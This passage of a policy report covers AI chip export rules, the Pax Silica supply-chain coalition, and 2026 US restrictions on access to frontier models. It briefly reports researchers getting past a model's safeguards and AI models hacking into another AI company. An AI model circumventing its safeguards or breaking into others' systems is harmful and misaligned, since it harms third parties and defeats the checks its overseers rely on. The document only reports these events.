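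The rule set out how governments could get a higher cap, but CSIS described the top group as "off-limits" and urged Washington to set clear requirements for moving up. In the incentive model, p was therefore close to zero, because building more data centres or designing a chip would not have moved a country into the top group. Companies, however, had a reason to replace Chinese equipment, since that could bring them validated status.

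### Reactions to the rule

The European Commission objected the day the Biden administration released the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Ten EU members were in the top group and 17 were not, although all 27 share a single market and a common list of controlled dual-use goods. Washington had wanted the whole European Community in the missile regime also because its members shared a market. The Commission's objection was good, although EU members enforce the common list separately, some better than others.

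CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most from the rule. Malaysia's data centres were growing quickly, and Chinese companies were among the main customers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. CSIS expected India to lose the second most, with about 3,000 megawatts planned, but American cloud companies backed more of India's projects and could have brought in chips under their own authorisations.

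The Gulf states were in the middle group, but the United States had already required licences for chip exports to them since 2023, so the new routes would have made some purchases easier. CSIS thought the United Arab Emirates was well placed to get validated status for its companies because it had spent months negotiating with Washington over a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

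Nvidia said the rule would damage innovation and do nothing for American security. Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, campaigned against it because the investment would probably have broken the 7% limit. In February 2025, Microsoft asked the new administration to keep the security standards but drop the caps. All three companies had sales at stake, but the caps were also the part of the rule that most offended friendly governments.

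Supporters included Anthropic, an American developer of frontier models, which stood to gain if foreign competitors had fewer chips. In April 2025 it asked the government to keep the rule but lower the limit on small orders, and to allow more chips for countries in the middle group that had secure data centres and signed agreements with Washington.

The best argument for the caps is that BIS cannot inspect every data centre, and a smuggler needs only one careless or dishonest buyer. If each country has only about as many chips as it can use, fewer are left over to reach China. The caps would have worked even where local officials were weak, whereas a conduct test depends on judging those officials correctly.

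The best argument against the caps is that they were certain to harm friendly countries, while the harm they were meant to prevent was uncertain. Few middle-group countries were likely to train a frontier model anyway, so the caps gained little there. But as CSIS puts it, telling a country that it will not win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". A government that accepts American controls on China may look for other suppliers once the controls apply to it too.

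Some control on diversion was easier to justify than these particular caps. The caps treated Poland and Yemen alike, which was a crude way to deal with smuggling, and the exception for small orders left a large gap in them.

### Interest in domestic and Chinese chips

CSIS predicted that well-funded middle-group countries would eventually build a "Third Way" of less advanced chips and open AI models that did not depend on Washington. In the model's terms, the caps would have raised V, the value of having one's own supply. These countries would be hedging rather than building to qualify, since a domestic chip would not have moved them into the top group.

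Some officials talked about alternatives to US chips. India's technology minister said in early 2025 that the country would have its own AI chip within three to five years. On 19 May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The ministry withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later.

Neither statement shows that the caps caused any investment. India approved its programme to subsidise AI computing in March 2024, ten months before the rule. The programme's first large order, in January 2025, was for about 18,700 chips, well under half the national cap. The Malaysian announcement came six days after Washington abandoned the caps, and its 3,000 chips were far fewer than the 49,901 H100s that Malaysia could have bought under them.

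Chinese chips were also a poor substitute at the time. CSIS put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia and expected China to keep most of its limited output for itself. In May 2025 the United States further discouraged buyers with guidance that treated three of Huawei's Ascend chips as off-limits to everyone, including buyers outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

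The government dropped the rule after only four months, before compliance began. Designing a chip takes years, and many governments would have waited to see what President Trump did before spending money. The lack of investment is therefore weak evidence against CSIS's prediction, and the statements are weak evidence for it. CSIS also thought the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace and expand the rule, which proved wrong within months.

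### Withdrawal and bilateral deals

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed relations with other countries. It promised a replacement but gave no date or details, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that the new policy might become part of tariff negotiations. The old rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure during that time whether parts of it still applied.

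The announcement came while Trump was visiting the Gulf. That week the United States and the Emirates agreed on a 5,000-megawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

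CSIS converts each company's allowance to about 133,000 H100s. The Biden rule would have let a validated company install about 100,000 by the end of 2025 and 170,000 by mid-2026. The Gulf companies got roughly what the Biden rule might have given them, and security conditions applied in both cases. The main difference is that the Biden rule let any middle-group company try to meet published requirements, while the Gulf governments negotiated their own terms and had a great deal of money to offer. Like India's nuclear waiver, these deals are hard for a less important country to copy.

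In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for particular foreign markets, and the government can offer financing and diplomatic support to the proposals it selects. The programme does not rank countries, and companies must still follow the export rules.

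The administration loosened its policy towards China as well. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS began to review such sales case by case. A cap on chip exports to Poland would have been difficult to justify while the US allowed these sales to China.

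### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds and replaces the Diffusion Rule. It deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, and it replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the administration's official term.

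Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, combined across linked data centres. A data centre that already serves such customers above this level has 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations.

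The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS can add more countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores the licence requirements that applied to certain countries before 2025 and removes the controls on model weights. It keeps American controls on foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, and these still apply worldwide. India and Poland, which were in the middle group in January 2025, have no national cap and need no licence for ordinary purchases.

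The new approach is closer to a pure conduct test, applied to a short list of suspect countries. It avoids offending most allies and concentrates enforcement where officials see the greatest risk. It also supports part of the case for the Biden rule, because an administration that rejected the caps also considers diversion through third countries a serious problem. It favours American cloud providers, as the caps would have done, because an American company in Malaysia can avoid the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

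Building more capacity has not improved these countries' standing. CSIS expected the 2025 caps to hurt Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil because of their ambitious data-centre plans, and all three are now on the list. Large data-centre markets give smugglers and Chinese customers more opportunities, so rapid growth may have prompted the restrictions. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, but it still ended up on the list 16 months later. Other governments therefore have less reason to expect a reward for tightening their own controls.

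## Pax Silica: a US-led coalition for AI supply chains

Chip licences control who can buy finished AI processors. Making those processors takes minerals, specialised machines, electricity and shipping from many countries. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of governments that promise to cooperate on this supply chain and reduce "excessive dependencies" within it. The coalition began with seven members and had 25 by August 2026. It has no published admission test, and members have so far received mostly promises rather than money or chips.

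### Three declarations

Governments have signed three separate declarations under the Pax Silica name. A country joins the coalition by signing the first.

| Declaration | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on AI supply chains, from minerals to models |
| AI Opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 | Pro-growth AI policy instead of strict regulation |
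| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure |

The original seven signatories were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the launch but did not sign, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* nevertheless counts both as founders, and lists Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD as guests.

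Qatar became the eighth signatory on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk. The United Arab Emirates was the ninth, and India signed in February. Finland and the Philippines joined at the same ceremony, according to SamSearch's *U.S. Department of State Welcomes New Members to Pax Silica Initiative*.

The coalition's biggest expansion came with its second summit in June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten new countries that week. They included Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The European Commission also signed on behalf of the EU.

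Published totals for Pax Silica differ slightly. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, put the total at 24 countries on 26 June. Panama joined three days later, which would explain ITIF's count of 25 in August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts the EU and Taiwan in addition to the 24 countries.

The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration are the original seven plus Qatar, the Emirates and India. Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did not sign. The signing took place at a "Founders Retreat", so the others may not have been invited.

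### What gets a country in

The *Pax Silica Declaration* sets no criteria for admission. Its signatories promise to work with "trusted partners" but do not define trust or explain how a country could earn it. The declaration does not give existing members a vote on new ones. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) reported that Helberg said in June the coalition would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". In practice, the US government seems to decide whom to invite.

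This has made expansion easy. Pax Silica grew from seven members to 25 in about eight months, whereas the Missile Technology Control Regime took six years to do the same. But Pax Silica's members have agreed to much less than members of the missile regime, who agreed to restrict their exports.

Bean describes a "hub-and-spoke" model in which the United States draws on each partner's strengths. The table is an unofficial grouping of some members by what they contribute.

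| Contribution | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States, Britain, Israel | Nvidia's AI chips, Arm's processor designs |
| Chip manufacturing | South Korea, Japan, Singapore | South Korean memory chips |
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan | ASML's chip-printing machines |
| Minerals | Australia, Argentina, Philippines | Lithium, nickel |
| Capital and energy | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Sovereign wealth funds, natural gas |
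| Ports and shipping | Panama, Singapore | The Panama Canal |

Almost any of these contributions could justify an invitation, so the list is at most a very loose test of capability. A useful contribution also doesn't guarantee membership. Canada has large mineral deposits, was in the top group under the 2025 chip rule and attended the launch as a guest, but it was still outside the coalition after the June summit, as was Mexico. Politics is a likelier explanation than any lack of capability.

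Pax Silica also has no clear test of a candidate's conduct. The supplier regimes expect candidates to have working export controls, which sometimes leads governments to improve theirs before joining. Pax Silica has no such requirement, so it gives candidates less reason to improve their controls.

### India and the United Arab Emirates

India was not at the launch, even as a guest, and some Indians worried that it had missed a chance to shape chip supply chains. According to *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced in January that Washington would invite India. India signed the next month, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. By contrast, its application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China has a veto, has been pending for ten years.

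India was admitted to Pax Silica without having to build anything first. Bhandari judges its position modest in nearly every part of the AI industry, and notes that it relies on processors from Nvidia and Google. But its companies rank among the top ten suppliers of backup power units and switchgear, which large data centres need. India also has a huge market, and American officials were worried about its dependence on Chinese technology.

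A recent interim trade deal may have helped India's case for entry. It commits both countries to set rules of origin, which determine where a product counts as made and can therefore limit its Chinese content. Bhandari thinks this will strengthen India's reputation as a trustworthy partner but does not describe it as a condition of entry.

The Emirates attended the launch without signing but were full members by February. They had capital and energy to offer, and had already agreed with Washington on the Abu Dhabi AI campus. In March Helberg named Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi wealth fund, as a participant in a planned investment consortium, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). Bhandari cites concerns that the Emirates were increasingly working with China on AI, but Washington admitted them without first requiring them to end that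 work. It may have wanted them as members partly to prevent closer ties with China.

### Planned funding and faster shipping

Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund* reported that in March 2026 the State Department announced it intended to work with Congress to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, factories and infrastructure. Helberg hoped to combine this with money from Mubadala, Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek in a consortium of investors who together manage up to $1 trillion in assets, though they have not promised to spend that sum on Pax Silica.

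Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

The most detailed project is Pax Pass, a system for moving AI-related goods through Panama. It would verify where shipments of chips and minerals came from, use AI to assess their risk, and speed up customs checks for cargo that qualifies. Helberg announced a $50 million commitment in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). By August, the State Department said it "seeks to commit" the money. The government's grant listing still showed total funding of $0, and as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

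Countries may not need to join Pax Silica to benefit from it. The U.S. Department of State's *Questions and Answers* (2026) told applicants that the $50 million would also have to pay for a second phase, which could include countries that Washington hopes to recruit. Bean notes that Indonesia, which had not joined, is one of the countries under consideration. Including non-members is a sensible way to attract them, but it reduces the advantage of membership.

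Other plans include the Foundry School (a training programme in advanced manufacturing with Stanford University) and an industrial hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against the hub. A Pax Silica project can therefore create considerable political difficulties for its host country, even though the declaration does not require any country to host one.

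### Access to American chips

Members promise to "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full range of AI technology. Bhandari considers this a reversal of the 2025 rule's limits on India. But the promise doesn't entitle anyone to chips. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports, and its decisions have not closely followed membership.

Singapore is the clearest example. It helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later the new US licence requirement for AI chips going to Singapore took effect.

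Membership does not explain the Emirates' access to American chips either. Washington approved G42's chip purchase a month before Pax Silica existed. It gave the Emirates a better export status in July 2026, after they had joined, but advanced chips still required licences. The State Department has piloted a "concierge" service to help members buy American AI chips faster, but a buyer that needs a licence must still get one from the Commerce Department.

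### Obligations and breaches

The main declaration states shared beliefs and intentions, with no deadlines, spending targets or inspections. Members intend to act "as appropriate" against unfair trade practices and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. The declaration has no procedure for dealing with a member that fails to do so.

The San Francisco Declaration is more specific about what its ten signatories want to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies are those whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems.

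The signatories called for stronger enforcement of their national rules. They also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. These groups could eventually produce something like the supplier regimes' common control lists. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

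If a member let controlled chips reach China, any punishment would probably come from American law, as the harshest penalties did after the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale. Washington could refuse licences or withhold project funding. Other members have much less protection if the United States breaks its commitments. Bhandari urges Washington to assure countries adopting American technology that they will not arbitrarily lose access to it, and expects India to keep hedging against too much dependence.

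### Supporters, critics and China

Bean supports the initiative because no country, including the United States, can secure the whole supply chain alone. He also thinks shipment tracking could help enforce export controls on chips and minerals. He acknowledges that the initiative has produced few tangible results, and calls for firm investments or congressional funding by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026.

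Critics have called the coalition non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The supplier regimes are also non-binding, but their members write common lists into national law, and Pax Silica has nothing comparable. The American focus is a problem for governments that want more control over their own technology. Helberg has dismissed digital sovereignty as "backward and counterproductive", according to the Asia Society. He wants countries to rely on partnerships with Washington instead, even though membership does not guarantee supply.

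The EU signed the declaration anyway. The European Commission said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that the coalition would improve coordination among trusted partners and create opportunities for European business. The declaration is also so general that signing it committed the EU to little.

The main declaration does not mention China, but the Asia Society considers China the obvious target of the language about coercion. Commentators in a Chinese state newspaper accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain (Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026)). The coalition is selective, but the main declaration does not prohibit members from trading with China. "Blockade" better describes American chip controls, which are several years older.

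### Does membership reward building?

A country that wants to join Pax Silica has a weak incentive to acquire a mine, a refinery or a chip factory. In the model used for the other clubs, building one raises p, the chance of admission, by an unknown amount, because Washington has published no threshold. B, the gain from membership, is still small. The coalition could have a larger effect by lowering K, the cost of building, if its fund helps pay for plants in member countries. It would then do more to encourage countries to build after joining than before.

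There is no good evidence that any country has built something in order to join. The Panama Canal, Qatar's gas industry and the Dutch chip-machine industry are all decades older than the coalition. One year is also too short to plan and finish a refinery.

If countries built mineral refining plants to qualify for membership, the other members would have good reason to welcome them, because a new source of refined minerals makes every buyer less vulnerable if an existing supplier cuts off exports. The main risk is that governments would waste money on plants that cannot compete. The Antarctic Treaty's reward for building research stations carries a similar risk of waste.

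Rewarding countries for building frontier models would be more dangerous. Each new developer would have another set of model weights to protect from theft, and could pressure its rivals to release models before testing them properly. Such rewards would do little to make anyone's supply of chips or minerals more secure.

The two kinds of capability overlap, however. The main declaration lists "frontier foundation models", along with minerals, energy and logistics, as areas where members should cooperate. Chips, electricity and data centres are also much of what a country needs to train such a model. The Emirates joined without a leading frontier developer, but the computing power they are installing in Abu Dhabi could help them create one.

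## Government control over who can use the most capable AI models

A country without a frontier model can use a foreign one over the internet, as long as the company that runs the model and that company's government both allow it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, and the public got access back 19 days later. The US government has since helped decide who gets powerful new models first, under a framework it has not published. The order renewed foreign interest in depending less on American AI, but few if any governments seem to have funded a new model or adopted a Chinese one because of it.

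### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Mythos, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The company initially shared it only with organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes developers' access standards as fragmented and ad hoc.

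President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the government a part in choosing who can use the most capable AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The test is secret. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, can give officials access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

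The order calls this framework voluntary and says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. But it also preserves departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards that blocked help with hacking and sensitive biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organisations that already had access to the earlier Mythos (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

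Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models within hours. The NSA, which had been testing Mythos, lost access too, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

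*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the two sides' disagreement about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed only minor flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the ban kept very little from attackers, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

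Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. But two weeks later officials asked another developer, OpenAI, to limit a release, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

The order's legal basis was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The Harvard Law Review points out that one of the two provisions the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered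 all foreign nationals. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised officials expanded early access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for their tests.

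The order therefore changed Anthropic's behaviour quickly, although some of these promises extended cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier. Foreign users had no comparable way to regain access, because the government was judging Anthropic's safeguards, and better conduct by a foreign government would not have satisfied it.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. The administration approved customers case by case, and its criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this should not become the normal way to release a model, because it kept the best tools from users who needed them,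 including cyber defenders and foreign partners.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran more tests, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI permission for the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. No published rule required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen the government force a competitor's best product off the market, so it would have found the request hard to refuse.

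### Who received access

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Existing Mythos users | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | Selected partners |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations | Selected partners |

More than 100 American institutions were on the list for Mythos 5, including large companies and government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Some American members of Glasswing were still waiting at the end of June.

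The letter of 26 June, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covered the foreign employees of approved organisations. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but the French government still needed an American licence.

The original order did not exempt allies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had helped check Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The European Commission had confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order covered only the two new models, so the Commission may have kept the earlier Mythos, but it needed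 Washington's consent to move to the newer one. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations, it said only that it was still working with the US government to include international partners.

According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an institute like Britain's would need American permission to test a model before its release.

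### Unpublished criteria

The executive order says early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it sets no test that a partner must meet. On 4 August officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, and the White House said it had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry do not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. A government that wants early access to an American model has no list of criteria to work on, not even a loose one like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's membership factors.

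The government may also have taken a larger role in choosing partners. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI would need official approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity programmes. The White House denied that it approves releases.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the capability threshold secret. A developer that knew the test could tune a model to score just below it, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons do not explain why the criteria for partners are also secret. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could quietly give one political party early access before an election and refuse the other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White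 House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

The case for testing models before release is much stronger than the case for secret lists of users. Forlini also reports that in July OpenAI confirmed its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed its own models had done the same three times. Testing might catch such behaviour in advance, but sorting users by nationality would not.

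### How model access differs from chip sales

A chip keeps working after delivery even if the seller's government changes the rules, but most leading American models run on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off a user at once. A country that only rents a model also has less protection than the host of a black-box enrichment plant, because it has nothing to seize.

Developers can also give different users different versions of a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, but when Fable's safeguards blocked a question, an older and weaker model answered it. A government can use such differences to give hospitals and banks more help with cyber defence than the public gets. But a developer can only sort users by what it knows about them. Anthropic could not check nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans as well.

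The company that develops a model also controls who can use it. Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing before the government took an interest, and it could still refuse a user whom officials had approved. A foreign government therefore needs permission from both the company and officials, and either permission can lapse. Reddie observes that this makes companies responsible for judging users' intentions, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

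Access restrictions stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because neither the company nor a government can recall downloaded copies, as eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Restricting an American model is also less useful if others can soon match it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, experts quickly concluded that other companies, some of them Chinese, had abilities like those of Mythos or soon would.

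### How other governments responded

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few models. He thought nobody had done anything wrong yet, but that countries would be at fault if they "don't build out and diversify" (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)).

President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to regain access. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, he led talks with other leaders and the heads of AI companies on gaining access to the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). A government can seek access now and still build an alternative for later. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that leaders at the summit wanted more independence but knew they could not rely on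 domestic models alone.

Some of the investment that looks like a response to Carney's remarks began before them, and the remarks themselves were not a spending decision. Cohere, a Canadian developer, used the summit to seek partnerships with every G7 country and promised them ownership of their models and data. It already had such partnerships with Canada and Germany, and had bought the German company Aleph Alpha earlier in the year, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). In February, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) had already described countries building their own AI in case the United States restricted access.

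Countries that build their own models in response are hedging against restricted access rather than trying to qualify for admission, since no published rule grants a country access to American models for having its own. In the incentive model, the June order raised the value of a domestic supply (V) but not the chance that building brings admission (p). The order probably strengthened the argument for domestic models in many countries, but six months is a short time for budgets to reflect that. CFR's *The U.S. is losing the AI credibility war to itself* recommends faster access for allies, which would weaken the argument if allies trusted that access to last.

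### The turn to Chinese models

Companies acted faster than governments. American firms' use of Chinese AI services rose sharply in June, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to the Chinese model families GLM and Kimi. In August, Thomson Reuters announced a document-review model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, for work it had previously done with Anthropic's Claude (Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026)).

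Price explains at least part of this. Some of the Chinese models cost a twentieth as much as Mythos, and Coinbase said that switching, along with other measures, had nearly halved its AI spending. Thomson Reuters also cited lower costs. Shares in Z.ai, the developer of GLM, rose by more than 30% on the first trading day after the ban, but Fortune (2026) notes that the company had also just released a new version. Chinese open-weight models were already "unavoidable" around the world before the order, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

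In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's success revived efforts within the administration to ban advanced Chinese models. A ban could stop American companies from using these models, but other governments could still download any whose developers had published the weights.

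## Proposed AI agreements and the alternatives open to excluded states

No treaty yet controls who may have advanced AI, but researchers have drafted terms for one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell advanced chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI to a common standard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would bar its members from developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. A state that dislikes these terms or is refused membership could build models jointly with other middle powers, join a new organisation led by China, or use models with published weights.

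| | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The United States and allies that make chips or chipmaking machines | The United States and China, with as many others as possible |
| What a joining state accepts | Common rules for frontier AI, and chip tracking | A ban on large training runs and some research |
| What it receives | Advanced chips in large quantities | Monitored chips, and assurance that other members have stopped too |
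| Who checks | A new international agency, with audits | A new international agency, with inspectors in data centres |
| Outsiders | No large purchases of advanced chips | No chips, and possible sanctions, sabotage or attack |

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal is modelled on the NPT's link between safeguards and nuclear trade. A new International AI Agency would set standards for national regulation, which might include risk assessments before large training runs, protection of model weights, reports on data-centre use and independent safety tests. A country that lost access to chips for failing to meet the standards could regain it once it complied. Access would depend on conduct, so a country could qualify without a chip industry or a frontier model.

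Only a few governments would have to agree at the start, because the companies that dominate chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59. The controls would also cover less than 1% of high-end chips. Outsiders could not easily stockpile these chips, because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

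Belfield would introduce the checks in stages. Each advanced chip would get a unique ID, and six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, could supply most of the data for a registry of transfers. Auditors would then inspect suppliers at random. Later chips might contain hardware that confirms their location or limits how many can work together. Members would not withhold chips from non-participating states until the fourth stage.

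The main objection is that the agreement would divide countries much as the NPT does, and would probably leave out China, the outsider most able to build its own chip industry. Belfield expects the new agency to consist of American allies, but replies that US export controls already exclude China and encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, while the agreement would at least offer China a way back in.

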